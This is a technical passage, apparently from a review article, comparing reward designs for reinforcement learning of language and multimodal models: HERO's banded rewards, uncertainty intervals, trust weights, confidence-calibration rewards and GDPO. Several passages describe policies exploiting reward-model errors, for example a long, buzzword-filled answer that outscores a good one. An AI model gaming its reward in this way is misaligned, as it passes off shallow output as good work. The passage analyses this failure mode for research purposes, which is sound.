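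Tao and colleagues call the high-variance prompts difficult and argue that the policy learns more from them. But the scores for a prompt could also vary because the reward model is unreliable on it, in which case it might be better to discount those scores.

The paper's equation multiplies the rewards by the weight, although its heading mentions reweighting advantages. Full GRPO cancels any factor common to all the rewards for a prompt, so the weight can affect training only if the implementation omits the division by the standard deviation or applies the weight to the advantages afterwards. Accuracy rose with the weight, from 60.8% to 62.0% on easy-to-verify benchmarks and from 69.4% to 73.2% on HardVerify-Math. If the training followed the equation and used full GRPO, these gains must be due to chance.

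### Results on text-only mathematics

The main experiments used Qwen3-4B-Base, a text-only model with four billion parameters. It was trained first on 2,000 of its own correct solutions, then with GRPO on 2,000 problems, with eight rollouts per problem. Separate runs used only easy-to-verify problems, only hard-to-verify problems, or 1,000 of each. The table gives average accuracy on four easy-to-verify benchmarks, then on two hard-to-verify ones, where GPT-4o compared the model's answers with reference answers. Before reinforcement learning, the averages were 48.2% and 47.1%.

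| Training problems | Reward model alone | Verifier alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Both | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

HERO did best in every row, but its lead was much smaller when all the training problems were hard to verify. The verifier accepts few answers to such problems, so it can do little to guide the reward model. The way the team chose the problems may also have reduced the lead. They generated a solution to each problem and kept those whose answers the verifier rejected. That would include problems the model got wrong, so part of the set may be hard to solve rather than hard to verify.

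HERO also had the best averages with a weaker model, OctoThinker-8B, regardless of which problems it was trained on. But after training on easy-to-verify problems, OctoThinker scored lower on HardVerify-Math with HERO (28.4%) than with the verifier alone (31.6%).

The reward model's results on all four easy-to-verify benchmarks are identical for the hard and mixed training sets, which looks like a copying error. One of these scores is 79.6% on MATH500, but accuracy on that benchmark fell almost to zero in both runs plotted elsewhere in the paper. The table probably reports scores from models saved before that drop, which would make the reward model look safer than it was.

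A simpler way to fix an overly strict rule is to have a language model compare the answer with the reference. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge, the trained model scored 62.5% on the hard-to-verify benchmarks after training on easy-to-verify problems, and 63.3% after training on the mixture. HERO scored 3.8 points higher in the first case and only 0.8 higher in the second. Much of HERO's gain over the rule may therefore be possible without a learned quality score.

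### Which part of HERO helps

Tao and colleagues also removed each band in turn, using easy-to-verify training problems. The hard-to-verify results here are for HardVerify-Math alone.

| Bands in use | Easy-to-verify benchmarks | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 59.4 | 62.2 |
| Accepted answers only | 60.3 | 65.2 |
| Rejected answers only | 61.4 | 68.4 |
| Both | 62.0 | 73.2 |

Ranking the rejected answers helped more than ranking the accepted ones. According to the paper, this is because ranking rejected answers teaches the policy about different kinds of error. Some rejected answers may also be right, and the reward model can move those towards the top of their band.

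The best band width depended on the training data. For easy-to-verify problems, widening the bands from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered accuracy on HardVerify-Math from 73.2% to 68.6%. For the mixture, 0.1 was better than 0.05 or 0.2. Using a reward model with 72 billion parameters instead of 7 billion made little difference. Scores rose by 0.8 points on the easy-to-verify benchmarks and fell by 1.8 points on HardVerify-Math.

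### What the bands cannot correct

A right answer that the verifier rejects stays in the low band. Suppose the policy solves the triangle four times, and the verifier accepts "70" but rejects "seventy degrees" and two answers of 80. The reward model gives "seventy degrees" a score of 4 and the two wrong answers 1 and −2. With bands of 0.1, "seventy degrees" gets a reward of 0.1 and an advantage of −0.32. Its advantage would be −0.58 with the verifier alone, so HERO reduces the penalty without removing it. If the verifier had rejected all four answers, "seventy degrees" could have received a positive advantage.

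Rescaling can also magnify trivial differences. If two accepted answers score 5.00 and 5.01, they get rewards of 0.9 and 1.1, as if they had scored 1 and 5. The gap between the bands keeps this effect small when the verdicts within a group differ. If all the verdicts are the same, there is no gap, and HERO only shifts and stretches the learned scores. Full GRPO undoes this, so the advantages are the same as with the reward model alone, however narrow the band is.

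*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a text-only study of recommendations, describes a similar case. The reward for a recommended item is the share of people who named it. Recommending an item that one of 40 people named can then get the same advantage as recommending one that all 40 named. One training run with this reward diverged, but another that also controlled response length did not, so the paper treats the effect as a worst case. HERO's prompt weight, where it works, reduces the influence of groups with similar scores but never removes it.

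This matters most on hard problems, where the verifier often rejects every answer and the reward model is easiest to exploit. The training curves in the later version of Tao and colleagues' paper come from easy-to-verify problems, on which the reward model alone was also stable, so they don't show whether HERO avoids a collapse on hard ones. After 300 steps, HERO's accuracy on MATH500 was 84.2%, against 80.2% for the verifier alone. HERO's curve started 3.6 points higher even though both runs began from the same model, so some of the final difference is probably noise.

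### Multimodal tests of the same idea

*Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) tested a method similar to HERO's upper band. For each image question, a language model ranks only the answers the verifier has accepted. Each accepted answer's score is the share of the other accepted answers it beats, counting a tie as half. The method subtracts the average of these scores from each one and adds the result to the verifier's reward of 1. If one of four accepted answers ranks first, two tie for second and one ranks last, their rewards are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. Wrong answers still get 0. Because the language model can declare ties, the method can avoid turning a trivial difference between answers into a large difference in reward.

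Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a multimodal model, was trained with four different rewards and tested on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks. The last column leaves out right answers whose reasoning supports a different conclusion, such as a solution that derives −11 and then gives 10 as its final answer.

| Reward | Accuracy | Accuracy with consistent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 49.0 | 47.3 |
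| Verifier alone | 53.6 | 47.4 |
| Verifier plus a reward model's score for each step | 49.1 | 46.8 |
| Verifier plus a judge's score for each answer | 53.8 | 52.3 |
| Verifier plus a ranking of accepted answers | 55.9 | 54.7 |

With the verifier alone, accuracy rose by 4.6 points, but nearly all of the gain came from answers that contradicted the reasoning given for them. Ranking the accepted answers corrected most of these contradictions. It also raised plain accuracy 2.3 points above the verifier alone, though this gain is less certain. The judge reads only text, so it can detect that a solution contradicts itself but can't check an angle against the picture.

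Fan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SophiaVL-R1*, show that simply adding a learned score to a verifier's reward can hurt a multimodal model. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model with the verifier's reward alone, and again after adding a reward model's 0-to-1 score for reasoning quality. Adding the score lowered results on five of seven benchmarks, including MathVista, which fell from 69.9% to 67.4%. The reward model was weak, ranking only 48.6% of pairs correctly on VL-RewardBench. The researchers then reduced the score's influence over time, and reduced it further for any prompt where wrong answers got higher reasoning scores than right ones. With both changes, the model did better than with the verifier alone on all seven benchmarks, reaching 71.3% on MathVista.

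A study of a multimodal agent that edits video, *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), found a similar problem. When the agent also received a judge's score for each turn, that score kept rising after the 30th update while the reward for the finished video fell. The agent ran out of turns in 44.1% of rollouts, compared with 0.3% when it was trained only on the finished-video reward. Reducing the judge's weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 brought performance on three of the four kinds of task back to about the level reached with the finished-video reward alone. On the fourth, it raised the gain over the untrained model from 0.050 to 0.141.

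*Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* (Tan, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes Argos, a system that brings the image into the learned part of the reward. The policy uses points to mark the objects it mentions, and vision models check whether each point falls on the right object. Another model estimates how well the reasoning supports the answer. These two scores count only if the answer's accuracy reaches a threshold. The reward is then a weighted average of the accuracy, point and reasoning scores. With equal weights, a right answer that scores 0.5 for its points and 0.6 for its reasoning gets (1 + 0.5 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.7. A wrong answer gets 0 however accurate its points are. Argos did well on spatial reasoning and robotics tasks, but the team also used it to select training examples, so those results don't isolate the effect of the threshold.

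These designs resemble HERO's upper band more than its lower band, although the lower band contributed more in the text-only experiments. As of December 2026, HERO's ranking of rejected answers appears to be untested on multimodal models. The triangle would suit such a test, but the photograph would not, because it has no verifier. Tao and colleagues left out multimodal tasks for this reason, but suggest that a judge with a written list of criteria could take the verifier's place.

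## Can training allow for how uncertain a reward is?

HERO limits how far a learned score can move the reward, but the limit is the same whether the score is reliable or close to a guess. To allow for uncertainty, a developer can give less weight to scores that are probably unreliable, or reward the policy for stating its own confidence accurately. These methods solve different problems, because making the policy's confidence accurate doesn't correct the reward model's errors. Discounting a learned score helped one multimodal model score 1.4 points higher on MathVista than it did when trained with the verifier alone. Rewarding accurate confidence cut the policy's expected calibration error (ECE) by 41% to 58% compared with the strongest alternative in one multimodal study, and by 11% to 14% compared with ordinary training in another.

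### Scores with intervals

An ordinary reward model gives a description of the dog a single number, such as 2. An uncertainty-aware reward model adds a lower and an upper bound. *RewardUQ* (2026), a text-only comparison of such models from ETH Zurich, computes the bounds as

$$r(x,y) \pm \beta\,u(x,y)$$

where $u$ is the estimated uncertainty of the score and $\beta$ sets how wide the interval is.

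Suppose one description scores 2 and another scores 1, which implies a 73% probability that the first is better. If the uncertainty interval around each score extends 0.25 on either side, the true gap could be from 0.5 to 1.5, and the probability from 62% to 82%. If each interval extends 1 on either side, the two overlap and the probability could be from 27% to 95%. The reward model's ranking is then little better than a guess, even though the scores are the same.

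A reward model's confidence can be near 50% because annotators would split evenly over two good descriptions, no matter how many annotators the developer asked. It can also be near 50% because the training data held few comparisons of this kind. The interval should widen only in the second case, where more data would help.

*RewardUQ* compares four ways of estimating $u$. Two measure how much scores differ between members of an ensemble. One ensemble has 20 small networks on top of a shared language model, and the other has eight sets of small adjustments to the language model itself. The third method switches off random parts of a single model 20 times and compares the resulting scores. The fourth calculates how precisely the training data determine the weights of the model's final layer.

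Adding a constant to all of a model's scores doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss. One ensemble member could score every description 5 points higher than another, and the interval would be wide even though the two agree on every ranking. The ensembles in the study therefore include a training term that pulls each member's scores towards zero.

The researchers trained on three preference datasets, with language models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and tested on RewardBench. Their score rose for correct rankings whose intervals did not overlap and fell for wrong ones. The final-layer calculation did best in most settings, but it did worse than the 20 small networks when the training data came from UltraFeedback. The size of the language model and its earlier training mattered more than the method, and starting from an existing reward model helped most when the method left the language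 model unchanged.

The ECE was mostly below 0.10. The researchers computed it separately for chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning before averaging, so errors in different categories could not cancel. But they published only the average, which could be 0.10 even if the error in one category were 0.40. Their measure for the bounds is easier to satisfy, because it penalises a bound only when the true frequency falls outside it. An interval from 0% to 100% would get a perfect score.

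They did not use the intervals in reinforcement learning or test any multimodal model. Intervals from an ensemble may help least with the main weakness of multimodal reward models, their reliance on text. If all 20 members learned the same textual clue from the same data, they would produce the same wrong ranking and the interval would be narrow.

### Conformal intervals in GRPO

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to use intervals in the policy update. Its text-only reward model learns from numerical ratings and predicts a series of quantiles, such as the 5%, 10% and 15% quantiles. The rating should fall below the 5% quantile 5% of the time, and so on. For the 90% quantile, the loss penalizes a prediction that is too low nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. The median serves as the reward.

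These predictions may be overconfident, so a second step, called conformal prediction, corrects them using 20% of the training data, which the developer holds back. Suppose the quantiles divide the possible ratings into 20 bands, each with a predicted probability of 5%. If the predictions were exact, the narrowest block of 18 neighbouring bands would contain the rating 90% of the time. For each held-out response, the procedure counts how many bands the block must include to contain the actual rating. With 999 held-out responses, it sorts the counts from smallest to largest and takes the 900th. If that count is 19, every new response gets an interval of 19 bands.

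The policy update treats a wide interval as a sign of noise. Write $\Delta_i$ for the width of response $i$'s interval and $\eta_i$ for the noise variance. For 90% intervals,

$$\eta_i = \left(\frac{\Delta_i}{1.645}\right)^2, \qquad v = \max\big(0,\ \mathrm{var}(r) - \mathrm{mean}(\eta)\big) + \zeta$$

$$\tilde{A}_i = \frac{v}{v + \eta_i}\cdot\frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\sqrt{v}}$$

Here $v$ is the part of the group's variance that noise does not explain, and $\zeta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The first fraction in the advantage is close to 1 for a reliable score and close to 0 for a very noisy one. (In a normal distribution, 1.645 standard deviations is half the width of a 90% interval. Dividing the full width by it doubles the estimated noise, so the formula discounts scores more than its own assumptions justify.)

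This would keep GRPO from enlarging trivial differences between scores. If the noise exceeds the variance of the scores, $v$ and the advantages are both almost zero.

The formula deals less well with outliers. In the paper's main example, the prompt asks for a brief, practical tip. A good response scores 8.0, while a long one full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20.0, which raises the mean of the four responses to 9.0. Ordinary GRPO gives the good response an advantage of −0.15 and the long one +1.66. If the noise variance is 100 for the long response and 1 for each of the others, the new formula cuts the long response's advantage to 0.40 but also lowers the good response's slightly, to −0.22.

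This happens because the formula still subtracts the plain mean, which the outlier has pulled up. Weighting each score by the inverse of its noise variance would lower the mean to about 5.4 and give the good response a positive advantage. If the outlier's noise variance rose above about 173, the average noise variance would exceed the variance of the group, and all four advantages would nearly vanish, including those of the three responses with reliable scores.

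Pan and colleagues tested the reward model but did not use it to train a policy. For each method of estimating uncertainty, they kept the half of the test responses with the least uncertain scores and measured how well those scores predicted the ratings. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in ratings that the scores explain.

| Dataset | Random half, no intervals | Best earlier method | Conformal intervals |
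|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

The conformal intervals did slightly better than the best earlier method on all three datasets. The methods also predict ratings differently, so part of the gain may come from better scores rather than better intervals. According to the abstract, the method also leads to less reward hacking and better alignment than standard GRPO. No experiment in the paper supports this, and the closing section leaves tests of policy training largely to future work.

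### What 90% coverage guarantees

Conformal prediction guarantees that the interval contains the rating at least 90% of the time, even if the quantile predictions are poor. The guarantee requires the held-out and new responses to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, as when both come from a random split of the same pool.

The 90% is an average over responses, so with equal numbers of photograph and mathematics prompts, the intervals could contain 99% of the ratings on photographs and 81% of those on mathematics. Pan and colleagues also prove the stronger result that coverage approaches 90% for almost every individual response as the held-out set grows. The proof assumes that the predicted quantiles converge to the true ones and that the ratings for each response have a single peak. A developer can't easily check either assumption.

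Reinforcement learning breaks exchangeability because the held-out responses come from the original dataset, while the policy may increasingly produce responses that exploit the reward model's errors. The guarantee does not prevent the interval for such a response from being narrow and wrong. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe shifts during training may make the intervals less reliable, and suggest recalibrating as training proceeds, which would require new ratings of the policy's current responses.

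A reward can be uncertain because ratings are noisy or because the response is unfamiliar. Quantiles describe how much ratings vary among responses like those in the training data. If annotators always agreed about short captions, the predicted interval for an odd new caption might be narrow. The methods in *RewardUQ* are meant to measure unfamiliarity more directly, so a wide conformal interval and a wide ensemble interval may not mean the same thing.

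### Checking the score against the verifier

On checkable tasks, a developer need not rely on the reward model's own estimate of its uncertainty. SophiaVL-R1, the multimodal model from Fan and colleagues, uses the verifier to test the learned score on each prompt. A reward model with three billion parameters gives the reasoning in each rollout a score from 0 to 1. Let $m_c$ be the average score of the rollouts with right answers and $m_w$ the average for those with wrong answers. The trust weight is

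$$\gamma = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m_c \ge m_w \\ e^{\,m_c - m_w} & \text{if } m_c < m_w \end{cases}$$

and the reward for rollout $i$ at training step $t$ is

$$R_i = V_i + 0.3\,\gamma\,e^{-t/T}\,S_i$$

where $V_i$ is the verifier's reward, $S_i$ is the reasoning score and $T$ is the total number of steps, 1,500.

Suppose two right solutions to the triangle have reasoning scores of 0.5 and 0.4, and two wrong ones have 0.9 and 0.6. The averages are 0.45 and 0.75, so the weight is $e^{-0.3} = 0.74$. At the start of training, the reasoning score can then add at most 0.22 to the reward instead of 0.30. This discount is mild, and the weight would still be 0.37 if every wrong solution scored 1 and every right one scored 0. The schedule also ends at 0.37, so with full trust the largest possible bonus falls from 0.30 to 0.11.

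| Reward | MathVista | MathVerse | MMMU | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 69.9 | 45.3 | 58.0 | 83.4 |
| With the reasoning score | 67.4 | 46.3 | 56.7 | 82.6 |
| With the score and the schedule | 70.2 | 47.8 | 60.0 | 83.7 |
| With the score, the schedule and the trust weight | 71.3 | 48.8 | 61.3 | 85.4 |

On three of these four benchmarks, the schedule improved scores more than the trust weight did. On MathVista, the schedule added 2.8 points and the weight added another 1.1. Fan and colleagues did not test the weight without the schedule.

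They tried a linear schedule over the same range, keeping the trust weight. It scored 70.2 on MathVista and 84.1 on MMBench, close to the results without the weight. They take this to mean that the exact shape of the schedule matters little. But if a loss of about one point is unimportant, a gain of about one point is weak evidence that the trust weight helps.

Fan and colleagues also tested whether the reward model's own uncertainty would work as well as the verifier. They drew three reasoning scores for each response and used $e^{-\text{variance}}$ as the weight. This gave 69.1 on MathVista and 85.1 on MMBench, below the version that uses the verifier. But the variance of three numbers between 0 and 1 is at most 0.22, so the weight can never fall below 0.80. Because this formula barely discounts anything, the result is weak evidence about uncertainty estimates in general.

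The trust weight needs both right and wrong answers in a group. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, only the reasoning scores differ. Full GRPO then cancels the factor of 0.3, the trust weight and the schedule, as it does with HERO's bands, so the reasoning score counts as much at step 1,500 as at step 1. The schedule therefore reduces the reward model's influence only on prompts with mixed results.

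For questions with free-text answers, Fan and colleagues count an answer as right if its word overlap with a reference is at least 0.5. This extends the method to more tasks but makes the check less reliable. A good description of the dog in different words would count as wrong, and the weight would then fall if the reward model correctly gave the reasoning behind it a high score.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

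Other methods leave the reward model alone and calibrate the policy. The policy writes a confidence next to its answer, and part of the reward depends on how well the two match. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, start from a reward that earlier text-only work introduced:

$$R = a - (c - a)^2$$

Here $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. The Brier score is the average of the squared term over many answers, and a lower score is better.

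Suppose a policy solves problems like the triangle 60% of the time. If it always states 90% confidence, it gets 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 for a right answer and 0 − 0.81 = −0.81 for a wrong one, or 0.27 on average. If it states 60%, it gets 0.84 and −0.36, which average 0.36. For a policy that is right with probability $p$, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence $c$ equals $p$, where the average is $p^2$.

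The reward therefore also rises with accuracy. It needs the separate mark for a right answer because, with the squared term alone, a policy could get the maximum reward by always answering wrongly and stating 0% confidence. The squared term gives GRPO a signal even when every rollout is wrong, since rollouts with lower stated confidence get higher rewards.

### Separate confidence in seeing and reasoning

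A policy can get the triangle problem wrong by misreading a label or by subtracting incorrectly. Xiao and colleagues have the policy describe the image and state a visual confidence, then reason and state a second confidence. They combine the two with a harmonic mean, which stays closer to the lower value, because an error in either step is enough to spoil the answer. If the visual confidence is 0.3 and the reasoning confidence is 0.9, the result is 0.45, lower than the ordinary average of 0.6.

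The verifier can mark the final answer but not the description, so the method hides 80% of the image at random and measures how much the policy's token probabilities change. A large change suggests that the description depends on the image. The method also measures how concentrated the probabilities are on a few tokens. It combines both measures into a target for the visual confidence, and it penalises visually uncertain tokens up to 10% more when an answer does badly.

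Gemini 3 Pro judged 1,500 descriptions to test the substitute, visual confidence. When one description was correct and another incorrect, visual confidence was higher for the correct one about 75% of the time. However, the method rescales the target within each batch so that an average description gets 0.5, even if the policy reads 95% of pictures correctly. Visual confidence can therefore show which descriptions are less reliable than others, but not how often they are right.

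The table gives averages over 13 benchmarks for a model with four billion parameters, with each row adding one component.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 51.6 | 0.421 |
| Squared-error reward | 70.4 | 0.167 |
| With two confidences | 70.1 | 0.164 |
| With the target for visual confidence | 71.5 | 0.121 |
| With extra penalties for uncertain tokens | 72.7 | 0.098 |

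The simple squared-error reward brought most of the improvement, and splitting the confidence made almost no difference until the visual part had its own target. For a model with eight billion parameters, the ECE fell from 0.401 to 0.071, compared with 0.171 for the strongest alternative. (The paper's text gives the starting value as 0.204, which contradicts its table.)

The average combines very different results across tasks. After training, the smaller model's ECE was 0.017 on A-OKVQA, a set of everyday questions about photographs, and 0.335 on the university-level MMMU-Pro. The strongest alternative's ECE on MMMU-Pro was 0.340, so the method hardly helped there.

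A test without images gives clearer evidence that the confidence responds to the image. Xiao and colleagues removed the images from mathematics problems that need them. The original model's average confidence fell only from 93% to 70%. With the squared-error reward alone, it fell from 94% to 53%, and with the full method from 83% to 22%.

### Comparing confidence under image corruption

*Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* replaces the squared error with comparisons between rollouts. Within a group, each right answer should have a confidence at least 0.05 higher than each wrong one. If a right answer has a confidence of 0.70 and a wrong one 0.90, the penalty is 0.05 − (0.70 − 0.90) = 0.25. A second penalty applies when the policy's confidence does not fall enough on a corrupted copy of the image, and the required fall grows with the severity of the corruption.

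The researchers trained three models on multiple-choice questions and tested them on six benchmarks, with clean images and with eight kinds of corruption. Each cell below gives the result on clean images, then on severely corrupted ones.

| Model and training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-3.5-8B, GRPO | 43.7 / 43.6 | 0.354 / 0.364 | 0.384 / 0.388 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B, both penalties | 55.2 / 53.3 | 0.303 / 0.320 | 0.307 / 0.325 |
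| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GRPO | 52.7 / 50.0 | 0.319 / 0.342 | 0.341 / 0.359 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, both penalties | 59.0 / 56.8 | 0.287 / 0.302 | 0.308 / 0.319 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO | 63.0 / 61.8 | 0.323 / 0.340 | 0.335 / 0.352 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, both penalties | 64.3 / 62.4 | 0.270 / 0.294 | 0.285 / 0.313 |

The penalties improved every figure, but the stated confidence was still inaccurate. A policy that stated 50% for every answer would have a Brier score of 0.25, better than any in the table. The confidence remained inaccurate partly because a policy could satisfy the ranking penalty completely by stating 95% for every right answer and 90% for every wrong one, which would still be far too confident.

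The training also did not make confidence much more robust to image corruption. From clean to severely corrupted images, the ECE rose by 0.015 to 0.024 with the penalties and by 0.010 to 0.023 without them. This is a weak test, because accuracy fell by less than three points throughout, which suggests that many of the questions may not depend on fine visual detail.

The separate results for the ranking penalty need checking. For both Qwen models, the penalty raised accuracy by exactly 3.0 points, and the ECE and Brier score each by exactly 0.010, on clean, mildly corrupted and severely corrupted images. Independent measurements would rarely show such uniform changes.

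### A bonus that cancels

*SAVOR* combines the squared-error reward with a reward for answering "I am not sure" when most rollouts for a prompt are wrong. On a benchmark of questions about whether particular objects are in a picture, the ECE of an eight-billion-parameter model was 0.175 before training, 0.272 after ordinary GRPO and 0.085 after the full method. Removing the calibration reward from the full method raised the ECE to 0.268 but hardly changed accuracy.

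The calibration reward also includes a bonus when a group of rollouts has a lower ECE than the previous group. The ECE rose to 0.139 when only this bonus was removed. But every rollout in a group receives the same bonus, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean. If the training followed the published formula, the bonus had no effect and the difference is due to chance.

### When a reward model supplies the mark

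The squared-error reward depends on a label for whether the answer is correct, which usually comes from a verifier. If the label came from a learned reward model instead, the policy would learn to predict the reward model's label. For example, if the reward model marked fluent but false descriptions of a diagram as correct nine times out of ten, the policy would get the highest average reward by stating 90% confidence in them.

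## What is lost when several rewards are added up?

Many of the designs described so far add their rewards together. HARMO, for example, adds a length penalty and a format reward to its main score and computes the advantage from the total. The total doesn't show which rewards a response earned, and after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the result doesn't show how many it earned either. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, normalises each reward separately before adding them. In its text-only experiments on tool calling and mathematics, average accuracy was 0.3 to 3.2 points higher than when the raw rewards were summed. A multimodal captioning study found a much larger difference. But separate normalisation magnifies noise in a reward that has almost stopped varying, and some later reruns of GDPO did worse than a plain sum.

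### Two answers, two criteria

Suppose the policy answers the triangle problem twice, and each answer earns one point for being right and one for using the required format. If the totals are 0 and 1, their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1, the standard deviation is 1.41, and the advantages are again −0.71 and 0.71. Totals of 1 and 2 also give the same result. An answer that satisfies both criteria therefore changes the policy no more than an answer that satisfies one. (Liu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation. The other convention gives −1 and 1 in all three cases.)

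The better answer still gets the positive advantage every time, but GRPO loses the size of the difference, which matters when the policy learns from many prompts at once.

GDPO, short for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, changes the order of the steps. Write $r_{k,i}$ for reward $k$ of rollout $i$, with $n$ rewards and $G$ rollouts in the group. The method normalises each reward within the group, adds the results, and then normalises the sums over the whole batch of prompts:

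$$A_{k,i} = \frac{r_{k,i} - \mathrm{mean}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}{\mathrm{std}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}, \qquad S_i = A_{1,i} + \dots + A_{n,i}, \qquad \hat{A}_i = \frac{S_i - \mathrm{mean}_{\text{batch}}(S)}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}(S) + \epsilon}$$

When one answer meets both criteria and the other meets neither, each reward contributes 0.71 to the better answer and −0.71 to the worse one, so the sums are 1.41 and −1.41. When the totals are 1 and 2, one of the rewards is the same for both answers and contributes nothing. The table shows the better answer's advantage before GDPO's batch step.

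| Totals | GRPO | GRPO without the standard deviation | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.71 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

The batch step keeps the advantages from growing as the developer adds rewards. The sums in each group already average zero, so the step only divides every sum in the batch by the same number. If half the groups in a large batch had reward totals of 0 and 1 and the other half had 0 and 2, the better answers would get advantages of 0.63 in the first half and 1.26 in the second. Liu and colleagues report that some runs without this step failed to converge.

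More generally, if two rewards both vary within a group and have correlation $\rho$, the average squared sum of their normalised values is proportional to $1 + \rho$. GDPO therefore makes larger updates on prompts where the rewards agree, and none where they are exact opposites. For example, if three rollouts receive (1, 1, 0) from one reward and (0, 0, 1) from the other, these normalise to (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), which cancel. Liu and colleagues mistakenly write that these rewards would give non-zero advantages under GDPO, although each rollout's rewards add up to 1.

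### Equal totals from different rewards

In the two-answer example, leaving out the standard deviation separates the same cases as GDPO. It helps less with more rollouts, because the advantage still depends only on the total. Here are four answers to the triangle problem:

| Right | Format | Total | GRPO without the standard deviation | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
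| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.75 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

Both versions of GRPO treat a right answer in the wrong format the same as a wrong answer in the right format. The plain-language summary of *GDPO* for the machine learning conference ICML gives a similar pair, an accurate but wordy answer and a brief but wrong one. Liu and colleagues counted how many different sets of advantages each method can produce. Leaving the standard deviation out of GRPO raised the count only slightly. GDPO's count was much higher, and the gap grew with the number of rollouts or rewards.

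A higher count is not necessarily an improvement, since adding random numbers to the rewards would also raise it. GDPO ranks the right answer higher in this table only because right answers are rarer in the group than well-formatted ones. If two answers were right but badly formatted and one was wrong but well formatted, GDPO would rank the wrong one higher. A developer who gives both rewards equal weight has arguably declared the two kinds of answer equally good.

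### Tool calling, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues trained two text-only Qwen2.5 models on tool calling for 100 steps, using about 4,000 examples and four rollouts per question. One reward ranged from −3 to 3 and measured whether the model called the right tools with the right inputs. The other was 0 or 1 and measured format. The table shows percentages on a function-calling benchmark, averaged over five training runs.

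| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 17.9 | 4.7 |
| | GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| | GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3 | 0 |
| | GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |
| 3 billion parameters | None | 31.9 | 58.4 |
| | GRPO | 39.2 | 81.6 |
| | GDPO | 40.9 | 82.2 |

The variant without the standard deviation never learned the format, probably because of the difference in scale. When four rollouts differ only in format, their totals differ by at most 1, while differences in correctness can reach 6. Full GRPO enlarges the small differences to the usual size by dividing by the standard deviation, a step the variant skips.

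The difference in scale also complicates the comparison between GRPO and GDPO. GDPO preserves more distinctions, but it gives the format reward as much weight as the correctness reward. Running GRPO with both rewards rescaled to the same range would help show which change mattered.

This problem doesn't arise in the mathematics experiment because both rewards are 0 or 1, one for a right answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained three text-only models for 500 steps on 40,000 competition-level problems, with 16 rollouts each. The accuracies below are averages computed from their results on five benchmarks. The last column covers AIME, a set of hard competition problems. Each cell gives the result for the untrained model, then for GRPO, then for GDPO.

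| Model | Average accuracy | AIME answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 51.7 / 51.8 / 55.0 | 91.5 / 10.8 / 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 68.0 / 68.3 / 68.9 | 85.6 / 2.1 / 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 71.8 / 70.6 / 70.9 | 71.3 / 2.5 / 0.1 |

GDPO's accuracy gain over GRPO is clear only for the smallest model, whose correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps of GRPO training. The paper highlights AIME gains of 6.3 points for that model and 2.3 points for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. But the 2024 AIME has 30 problems, so a gain of 2.3 points is less than one problem.

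The improvement in length is more consistent, probably because GDPO penalizes violations more heavily than GRPO when they are rare. Both methods earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, so violations became rare. Suppose 8 of 16 answers are right, and one of the right ones is too long. GRPO gives that answer an advantage of −0.85, the same as a short wrong answer. Before the batch step, GDPO gives it −2.78 and the short wrong answers −0.72. GDPO therefore discourages a correct but long answer almost four times as strongly as a short wrong one. This enforces the limit well but is hard to justify if correctness matters more.

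Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on programming problems for 400 steps. With rewards for passing tests and for keeping successful programs short, GDPO led to test pass rates 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher than GRPO on four benchmarks. When they added a reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were almost equal, but with GDPO the share of overlong answers was 2.7 to 4.1 points lower and the share of programs with errors was 0.7 to 2.0 points lower.

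### Reruns by other teams

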